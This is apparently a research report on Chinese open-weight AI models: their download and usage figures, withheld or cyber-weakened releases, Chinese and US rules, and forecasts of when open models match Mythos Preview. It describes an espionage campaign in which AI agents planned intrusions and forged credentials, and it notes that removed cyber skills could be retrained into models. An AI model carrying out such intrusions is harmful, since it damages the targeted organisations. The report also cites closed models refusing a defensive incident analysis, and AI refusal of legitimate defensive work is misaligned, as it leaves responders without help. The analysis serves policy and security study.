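Most of Qwen's downloads are recent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and found that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025, when each had roughly 325 million downloads. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million. In February alone, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, more than twice the combined total for the next eight developers.

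DeepSeek was ahead of Qwen in the earlier study partly because that study ended in August 2025, before most of Qwen's growth. The two studies also count downloads differently. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, and they warn that automatic downloads especially inflate the totals of small models. Qwen has many small models, so this probably raises its total more than DeepSeek's.

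Qwen also leads in derived models. It was the base for 69% of new ones in February 2026, compared with 11% for Llama. By August, Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to its figures quoted by Constellation Research. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

Alibaba's own figures are much higher. The company told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives and three billion downloads in six months. Six months at February's rate would be about 920 million downloads. Alibaba may be counting other download sites and other kinds of model, so its total shouldn't be compared with Hugging Face's numbers for Google and Meta.

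Qwen is also the most used open-weight family in scientific papers, a measure less affected by automatic downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at papers that used models from only one family. Of those published in 2026, 44% used an open-weight family and 22% used Qwen. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% and OpenAI's open-weight models in 0.7%.

### DeepSeek's lead on OpenRouter

Token counts measure how much text people process with a model, not how often they download it. Yicai journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* that OpenRouter handled 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 100 trillion of them, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined.

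Tencent's Hy4 Flash came second with 26.6 trillion tokens, followed by an earlier version of V4.1-Flash with 13.5 trillion and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash with 12 trillion, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). OpenAI's most used model had 7.4 trillion and Anthropic's had 6.6 trillion. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came seventh and eighth, with about nine trillion combined.

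DeepSeek's two models had 45% of the OpenRouter traffic. Adding the other known shares gives an HHI of at least 0.22, more than four times the figure for downloads. The two markets differ, since OpenRouter also offers closed models and the download data include image and speech models. But at least among OpenRouter's customers, usage is heavily concentrated on one developer.

This lead is also recent. In the week of 20 to 26 July, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 ranked first with 10.5 trillion tokens, according to 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. A week later, MiMo's traffic had halved and DeepSeek's V4 Flash led with 7.2 trillion. V4.1-Flash-1017 had 33.6 trillion in the week to 25 October, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and three times that five weeks later.

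#### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter's data exclude traffic on developers' own services, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps, as well as use of models that people download and run on their own machines. The excluded traffic probably includes most use of closed models, whose developers sell access directly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a main source partly because its figures favour models that customers can't easily get elsewhere.

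OpenRouter's figures can miss a very large amount of traffic. On 1 August, DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed eight trillion tokens through the coding tool OpenCode, 界面新闻 reports. That was more than the model handled on OpenRouter in the whole week, so most of it must have gone through other channels. Five of the eight trillion tokens came from free trials, which are weak evidence of what people would pay for.

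Tokens also don't measure how much work a model completes. An agent that sends the same long file to a model 50 times uses 50 times as many tokens as one that sends it once. When OpenRouter ranks models by money spent, seven of the top ten come from outside China, the reverse of the ranking by tokens. OpenRouter customers still pay more for closed models on some valuable tasks, such as writing software.

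### Why the orderings differ

| Measure | Date | First | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of models under a year old, without repackagers | August 2024–August 2025 | DeepSeek, 9.6% | Qwen, 4.6% |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | February 2026 | Qwen, 154 million | Next eight developers, 71 million |
| New derived models | February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% |
| OpenRouter tokens | 23–29 November 2026 | DeepSeek, 113.5 trillion | Tencent, 26.6 trillion |
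| General capability, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Moonshot | – |
| Cyber capability, Cyber ECI | 16 October 2026 | Z.ai | – |

Size explains much of the difference between downloads and capability. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. Six small Qwen3 models, the largest with eight billion parameters, had as many downloads in February as all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The small Qwen3 models run on a laptop or a single cheap chip. Kimi K3 needs a cluster, so few people have reason to download it.

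Downloads also undercount large models because one copy can serve many people. A hosting company may download Kimi K3 once and run it for thousands of customers. Token counts have the opposite bias, since they include those customers but miss a student who runs a small Qwen model at home. Qwen can therefore lead in downloads while DeepSeek leads in tokens.

To partly adjust for model size, Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of other models in its size class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were downloaded 17 to 20 times as often as expected for their size. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the best open-weight score on the ECI in December 2025, was downloaded much less often than expected.

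Price matters more on OpenRouter, where customers don't need their own hardware. The four most used models in the November week were all labeled "Flash", a name developers give to their faster and cheaper models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash processed nearly three times as many tokens as the full GLM-5.3. Z.ai develops both, so its reputation can't explain the difference.

More than 40 companies host V4.1-Flash-1017 through OpenRouter, and competition between them helps keep its price down, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. This competition is possible because the model's weights are open, so any company with suitable chips can host it. Customers pay on average about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. Input is so cheap partly because hosts store text they have already processed and charge little when a customer sends it again.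 Coding agents do this constantly, and they can send the model up to a million tokens at once.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model, processed less than a twentieth as many tokens as V4.1-Flash-1017. For many routine tasks, customers seem to prefer a very cheap model that is good enough, while those who need the best results may choose a closed model. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 11th on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. It was three points behind the leader when Willison wrote about it earlier that month, though a revision of the index may explain part of the change.

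### What attackers chose

On 29 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described an espionage campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. According to *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the attackers relied mainly on DeepSeek, which they combined with another commercial language model and an attack program called ARTEX.

The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, while AI agents planned the attacks and selected the commands. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got into nine organisations and continued working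 inside them.

Their techniques were mostly familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory. The organisation had probably never changed the keys, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's email. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that the agents let one operator try more techniques on more targets at once. The model mainly let a small team do more work.

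ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, so the attackers weren't tied to DeepSeek. They still used it for most of their work, although Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights had been due since late August, was the top open-weight model on the Cyber ECI. They may not have lost much capability, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat GLM-5.3 at finding flaws in web applications in A Security's November test.

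Cost is one possible reason. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That much input would cost roughly $13 at the average OpenRouter price for V4.1-Flash-1017, and about $1,200 at the $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI calculated for Claude Opus 4.6 in its cyber ranges. An espionage group could afford either for one target, but the difference would be large across 200 targets. The closed developers could also have blocked the requests or closed the group's accounts, and Chinese-speaking operators may have preferred a Chinese model.

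CrowdStrike's reference to "another commercial" model suggests that the group may have rented DeepSeek's model instead of downloading it, so the campaign doesn't show that the attackers needed open weights. Ding and Anderson write that open-weight models attract hackers by letting them run the models locally and change the settings. A group that rents the model from DeepSeek gets the low price but less control, and DeepSeek could in principle cut it off.

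Other reports suggest that DeepSeek is popular among attackers. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. But TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model. The OECD's incident record, *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), also lists ChatGPT and Claude Code, so attackers use closed models as well. These cases suggest that for ordinary intrusions, price and easy access can matter more than the top cyber score. But a cheap, weaker model may fail at attacks that need a new exploit.

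### Who would have been late without whom

These figures don't measure how much later an ability would have spread without a particular developer. A new Qwen model could have 100 million downloads whether a rival was two weeks or a year away from publishing an equally good one.

A heavily used model can still be easy to replace. MiMo-V2.5 lost half its OpenRouter traffic in a week, which suggests that many customers can switch models quickly. If DeepSeek's models disappeared from OpenRouter, much of their traffic might go to Tencent's or Z.ai's Flash models. Customers would probably pay more or get somewhat worse results, but the token counts don't show how much.

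Derived models are closer to evidence of dependence, because their makers started from a particular developer's weights. But many of the makers of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives could have started from Gemma or Llama, perhaps with worse results.

Usage data also don't measure what rivals learn from a model, since another developer needs only one copy to study it. Popularity may also slow a publisher's work on its next model, because chips that serve customers aren't available for training. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek limited free personal use of its own service from 16 November because it was short of chips and data centres.

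## Delayed, withheld and restricted releases

Between August and November 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing one model's weights, Alibaba kept a flagship model closed, and Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' cyber skills. The Chinese and US governments also wrote rules that affect Chinese open-weight models. These cases could show whether rivals fill the gap when a publisher delays, withholds or restricts a model.

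### Z.ai's two weeks

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It published the weights about two weeks later, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026).

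The hold applied only to the full model's weights. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's subscriptions and API, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence during the hold.

GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since late July, so the public already had a model of similar general ability. But GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, and no other open-weight model is known to have matched it on that skill before 28 August. The public therefore probably got that level of skill a full 14 days later than it could have. Two weeks is too short to show whether a rival would have released a comparable open-weight model.

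Z.ai also tightened the terms. GLM-5.2 had an MIT licence, while the model card for *GLM-5.3* lists a custom one. IlSoftware.it reports that some large companies that host the model for others must pass a Z.ai security review. This requirement gives Z.ai some influence over large hosting companies, but an attacker with a private copy can ignore it.

### One flagship without weights, two with weaker cyber skills

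Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without weights and said smaller open versions would follow soon. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports Alibaba's claim that the model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days earlier, so open-weight users already had a strong alternative. But if Alibaba's results are right, they still had no model as good as Qwen4-Max at coding.

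Alibaba also added security measures to Qwen4-Max, but security may not be the main reason it withheld the weights. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the company's closed flagships back to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, more than a year before China proposed its export rules. By April 2026, Alibaba was reserving its most capable models for paid access and aiming for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. However, in August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

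Alibaba's 2025 decision to keep Qwen3-Max closed is a better test than Meta's retreat of what happens when a leader holds back, because Alibaba still had the best open-weight score on the ECI at the time. DeepSeek took the open-weight lead two to three months later, but it did so by overtaking Alibaba's July model. If Qwen3-Max was clearly better than that model, the public may have waited longer for an open-weight model as good as Qwen3-Max.

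Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that Tencent reduced offensive cyber functions in Hy4 before publishing its weights in November, and that Moonshot did something similar before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive cyber material from training makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, though it can't eliminate the risk.

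It is unclear how much ability the two companies removed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still has no official estimate of its cyber abilities. An outside tester could compare the final version of Hy4 with the preview, whose weights have been public since August.

Because GLM-5.3's weights were already public, weakening Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could only stop attackers from getting a model better than GLM-5.3. A well-equipped team could also try to train the missing skills back into the weakened models, much as Z.ai added exploit building to an old base model.

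### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on China and technology. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the additions, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

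For large models, the draft controls "core technology". This includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture designs and methods that make training or running a model more efficient. Meeting any one of three thresholds is enough:

| Measure | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it, as of 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest used about a fifth of that |
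| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| "Global leading" level | Top ten in the world | Depends on the ranking |

ChinaTalk points out that the third threshold is the least clearly defined. The draft names no ranking body, and a model can qualify through usage, safety or training efficiency as well as performance. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 has only 552 billion parameters, but it draws more traffic than any other model on OpenRouter, so it might count as world-leading. The size threshold could soon cover more companies too. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. A developer could avoid that threshold by making a model slightly smaller.

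Accounts of the draft disagree about training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking thresholds as applying to models trained on "important data", which could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats such data as a separate reason for control, so on its reading a large enough model would need a licence even if its training data were harmless.

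China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would need only an export licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

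These bans and licences are still proposals, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on 16 October. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The commerce ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cites permission to use model weights as an example of licensing. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision with a temporary registration requirement like this. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to open-source releases.

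Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. In a summary posted on 20 November, Akin wrote that the list of controlled technologies and the scope of registration were unsettled. But the summary describes the comment deadline as still ahead, so Akin may have finished it before the consultation ended.

### A brake or a formality

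Bloomberg's account presents the planned ban as slowing the spread of frontier capabilities. Ding and Anderson link the ban to the weaker cyber skills of recent Chinese models. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told them that Beijing increasingly sees these skills as strategic assets that need tighter export controls.

In Interconnects, Brand and Lambert call the alarm over the proposal "overblown" because the government plans to approve open-source exports automatically. They also mention a view that the proposal is mainly about sales like that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Beijing later had that deal reversed. ChinaTalk makes a similar connection because the registration rule for foreign control would cover such a sale.

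The commerce ministry's statements support much of the Interconnects reading. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. Exports for open-source development could go ahead once the company registers, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat this promise as an exemption until the final rules contain it. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also found the promise of immediate clearance unclear in practice and thought the new requirements could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies.

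Publication has continued so far. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October and then released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models efficiently. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. It ranked near the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so it would very probably have counted as world-leading under the draft. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered the model, but the temporary rule did not stop the release.

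These releases don't prove that the final rules will be harmless. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk sees an incentive to release new models before the rules take effect. Many releases this autumn could be followed by a year with fewer.

The two readings mostly concern different parts of the draft. Automatic licensing can help with exports that need a licence, but not with exports that are banned. A general open-weight model may therefore face little more than paperwork, while one that can build attacks on sensitive systems might not be publishable. Moonshot's release of a strong general model with reduced cyber skills fits this division.

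The timing is only moderate evidence that the draft caused the reduction. References to Kimi K3.1 had appeared in public software libraries by 20 October, so Moonshot had probably finished most of the model before the announcement. It may have decided to limit the model's cyber skills earlier, or changed them in the last weeks of training.

In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. He had no doubt that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. It had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which suggested to him that officials did not yet see an unacceptable risk, but he thought cyber threats to China itself could change that. GLM-5.3's weights came out 11 days after his article, and Announcement 48 followed seven weeks later. The ministry's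 stated worries about attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems match the risk he described, though no official has named GLM-5.3 as the reason for the announcement.

### The American order on DeepSeek

On 24 July, the secretary of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. The department did not make the order public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The department cited the storage of user data in China, security weaknesses in DeepSeek's products and the risk of inaccurate or harmful output.

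The order also covers products that other companies developed using "DeepSeek implementations". Contractors must check what they have supplied or used and report anything they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders, but the civilian one is broader, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can ask for exceptions and that DHS must review its order every year.

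Private companies and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out. The order doesn't stop DeepSeek from publishing weights either. DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter kept growing after the order became public, so the order has had no visible effect on use there. The order may affect the pace of open-weight AI more through American developers who build on DeepSeek's work.

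### How long a gap should last

A small model shows why losing one publisher can cost a month in one market and many months in another. Suppose that each publisher works independently and has a constant chance of reaching some level of ability in the next month. If its rate is 1/12 per month, it needs 12 months on average. The public has to wait only for whichever publisher gets there first:

expected wait = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

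Four publishers, each with a rate of 1/12 per month, have a combined rate of 4/12, so the expected wait is three months. Losing any one of them lowers the combined rate to 3/12 and lengthens the expected wait to four months.

If one leader has a rate of 1/4 and three others each have a rate of 1/24, the expected wait is 2.7 months, slightly shorter than before. Without the leader, it rises to eight months. Two markets can therefore produce new open-weight models at nearly the same speed but differ greatly in how much they depend on one publisher.

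The extra wait has a simple form:

extra wait = chance that the leader would be first × wait without the leader

In the unequal market, the leader has a two-thirds chance of being first, and two-thirds of eight months is 5.3 months. In the equal market, each publisher has a one-quarter chance, and a quarter of four months is one month. A publisher can have a large effect only if it is often first and the others are slow to follow.

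The release record gives a rough value for the second term. In the seven cases on the ECI, another developer matched the leading model after an average of 78 days (about 2.6 months). If a leader would be first in half of cases, losing it would add about 1.3 months. That is closer to the result for the equal market than to the result for the market with a dominant leader, but the sample is small, and the calculation assumes that the followers would have been just as fast without the leader.

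A constant monthly chance of release is also unrealistic, because a developer in the last week of a training run is much more likely to publish next month than one that has just started. The formula is better for estimating average dependence than for forecasting the next release.

### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same summed rates to the people who want a capability, adding up their ways of getting it, such as developing it, stealing it, distilling it or using a foreign release. Withholding a model delays only those who have no quick alternative, so it may delay a small hospital's security team but not a government hacking group with several other options.

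Over a period t, releasing a model adds this much expected capability for a given group:

gain from release = usefulness × e^(−rate × t)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute by then. In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year, release gives attackers an average of 39% of its usefulness and defenders 50%. Defenders gain more because they would otherwise have waited longer for a substitute.

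Publishing may still be less safe than withholding. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, may have almost no substitutes for the model, so its release could give them nearly the full capability. A model may also help attackers more than defenders, and nobody can recall it if the harm is worse than expected. Commey finds that the case for release always gets stronger when skilled attackers can get substitutes sooner, but that other harms can still make withholding the better choice.

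He also works out when giving defenders an early copy is useful. They must put protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of success = d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × window))

Here d is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and a is the rate at which attackers find substitutes. Commey's baseline sets d at 2.5 per year, so deployment takes almost five months on average. With those values, a two-week window like Z.ai's has a 9% chance of success. If defenders needed two weeks on average, the chance would be 62%. Z.ai's hold may therefore have helped a company ready to install patches quickly, but it probably did little for one with a long approval process.

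A longer window doesn't always help. If deployment takes two years on average and attackers need three months to find a substitute, even a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, because attackers usually find the substitute before deployment is complete.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how restrictions can slow defenders. The company's response team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Closed models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey cautions that this one incident doesn't measure how often such refusals happen or how much GLM-5.2 improved the response.

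Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges of the assumptions, controlled access was best in 32.3%, almost as often as open weights with safeguards. He did not estimate the inputs from data, and nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute.

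### A shared rule and a shared source

Summing the rates works only if the publishers or routes are independent, and Commey acknowledges that his model excludes common shocks. A rule from Beijing that stopped several publishers at once would be such a shock. Suppose three of the four equal publishers are Chinese. Losing any one of them lengthens the expected wait from three months to four, so each looks easy to replace. Losing all three lengthens it to 12 months, an increase of nine months, whereas adding up the three separate losses would give an increase of only three.

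A rule that only delays releases does far less damage than a ban. A two-week approval process delays the first model at a given capability level by at most two weeks. The difference between automatic licensing and a ban therefore matters more than the number of technologies on the list.

Developers' progress is also not independent when they rely on a shared source. In the market with a dominant leader, the wait without the leader is eight months if the other three keep working at the same speed. But if they rely on the leader's papers, weights or outputs, they may slow down when it stops. If each developer's rate falls from 1/24 to 1/36 per month, the wait becomes 12 months. The slowdown would probably be gradual, since the leader's existing work would stay available.

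Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models, are exposed to both problems. Brand and Lambert ask whether the American order on DeepSeek could also apply to Nemotron. If it did, a measure aimed at a Chinese publisher would also restrict an American substitute.

Shared influences can also make a publisher easier to replace. If a closed developer's example prompts several open-weight developers to start the same work at once, they may finish within weeks of one another, and losing one of them then has less effect than the formula implies.

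### Likely substitutes outside China

On the available measurements, Amazon is the strongest candidate to substitute for the Chinese leaders. On 3 December, its model Ergo alone would have kept open-weight users within six months of the closed frontier. But Ergo is Amazon's first model at this level, and one release doesn't show how quickly the next will follow. Ergo also needs too much hardware to replace the smaller models that most people download.

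Reflection's Beam 1.0 has 501 billion parameters and a permissive licence that makes it easy to adopt. Brand and Lambert say it isn't the smartest open model, but they were impressed by how few tokens it needs for a task. Reflection launched it with more than 40 partners, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to PYMNTS. Those partnerships should help Beam spread, though wider adoption wouldn't in itself advance the frontier.

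Nvidia has a lasting reason to publish, because open models increase demand for its chips. It releases most of its training data, which helps other developers more than weights alone would. But Nemotron 3.5 Super is mid-sized, at 120 billion parameters, and Nvidia's reliance on DeepSeek makes the company a weaker backup if Chinese developers stop publishing. In March, Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines and others to share research, data and computing for open frontier models. This may speed up all the members, but they would all be set back if Nvidia lost interest.

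Mistral is based outside the United States and China, so a rule in either country would be less likely to stop its releases. It has the longest record of the four, though it has not led the open-weight field since 2024.

Together, these publishers make a long halt in general open-weight progress unlikely. A halt in cyber progress is harder to rule out, because none of them has a public result close to GLM-5.3's on exploit building and American developers may face rules of their own. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

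Developers may also consider what others have already released when deciding whether to publish a model. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 partly because its tests showed that the model would add little to the dangerous capabilities already available in open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even versions of gpt-oss trained for misuse did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier in biology and remained less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model in the risk areas tested.

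A developer that follows others can make that argument most easily. If the leading publishers withhold their next models, a later release adds more to what the public can already do, and a cautious company has a weaker case for publishing it. The same argument can push the field forward in small steps, because each release makes the next one look less important. Moonshot reduced the attack skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it could have argued that a similar level of skill would add little with GLM-5.3 already public.

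## Forecasts of when open models reach a given level

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The value of that head start depended on when an open-weight model would catch up, and several people published predicted dates. Such forecasts usually come from one of three calculations, which can give very different dates from the same record of model releases.

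### Adding a lag or extending a line

The simplest calculation adds the average lag to the closed model's release date:

arrival = T(target) + average lag

Open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in August 2026 based on the four-month general lag that Epoch AI measured in May. The 5.7-month lag that Lyptus found for cyber, as The Decoder reported, would put the date in late September or October. The lag of six to ten months in AISI's internal tests from 2025 would put it between October 2026 and February 2027. All three estimates assume that open-weight developers need about as long to reach this level as they did to reach earlier ones.

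A forecaster can also ignore the lag and extend the trend in open-weight scores until it reaches the target:

arrival = date of latest record + (target score − record score) / gain per month

Citizen Hacker's online tracker, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, fits trends to the best available score at each date on three benchmarks and extends them to Mythos Preview's scores. Each trend is based on five or six data points.

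This kind of extrapolation worked well on CyberGym. Citizen Hacker reports a score of 68.7% for GLM-5.1, released on 7 April. GLM-5.2, released 70 days later, scored 77.2%. A straight line through these scores reaches Mythos Preview's 83.1% on about 4 August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5%, on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, so the projection was less than a month early.

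The same line passes 100% on 21 December, which is impossible. Forecasters can avoid this by fitting the line to the log-odds of the score:

log-odds = log(score / (1 − score))

On a log-odds scale, each further percentage point counts for more as the score approaches 100%, and the trend line never reaches 100%. For CyberGym, the line reaches 83.1% on 15 August.

On ExploitBench, this method would have done badly. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and 41 days later Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. A straight line through these scores reaches Mythos Preview's 57.2% in early December. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, the line was at 38%, but the model scored 54.4%. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. A line through earlier scores can't predict a developer's decision to do that.

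Extending the trend in the lag itself requires the stronger assumption that open-weight developers will keep progressing faster than closed ones. If the lag falls from five months to two in half a year, open-weight models have made nine months of closed-model progress in six months. Open-weight developers can do this for a while because they can build on what closed developers have already worked out, but they lose that advantage when the lag reaches zero.

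Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve used to extend the trend. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Citizen Hacker finds that the wait between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score fell from 440 days to 106 in roughly two years. If the wait keeps falling by the same number of days each month, it will reach zero in under eight more months, but if it falls by the same percentage each month, it will still be about 68 days at that point.

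### The line that reached zero on 3 December

In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the company Doubleword, found that open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about summer 2024. A line of best fit, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026. He treated the date jokingly and explained why the line might be wrong.

On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind the closed frontier on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. It had also trailed on the Intelligence Index in late November.

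A single release can shift such a line's forecast by months. In Bulatov's series, which uses the same index, the release lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in mid-September 2026. A line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, reaches zero in late March 2027. To eliminate the lag by 3 December, open-weight developers would have had to match nine months of closed-model progress in the five and a half months after GLM-5.2.

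Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately. A falling lag on a composite index may therefore mostly mean that open-weight models have caught up in one skill. Once the lag in that skill is close to zero, the composite trend should flatten. A forecast of five months, based on the flat average, would have been closer to December's 93 days than a forecast of zero.

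### What would count as Mythos-level

Nobody can grade the forecasts about Mythos Preview without first choosing a test. These are its results from April and the best open-weight results on the same tests so far:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.1% | GLM-5.3, 84.5% |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2% | GLM-5.3, 54.4% |
| Complete ExploitBench exploits in 410 attempts | 56 | GLM-5.3, 50 |
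| ExploitGym tasks solved in two hours | 157 | GLM-5.3, 105 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 22 | Kimi K3, 17 |
| The Last Ones, full completions in ten attempts | 3 | Kimi K3, 1 |

An open-weight model has passed Mythos Preview only on CyberGym, the weakest of these tests. In April, GLM-5.1 was ahead of GPT-5.4 on CyberGym, although it solved only four ExploitGym tasks to GPT-5.4's 54. On ExploitBench, chance could explain the gap in complete exploits between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, but a forecast that required an equal score would not yet have come true.

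The gap was clearer on the cyber range. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was only one step better. GLM-5.3 may do better than Kimi K3, but it doesn't appear to have a public result on this range.

### The forecasts and how they did

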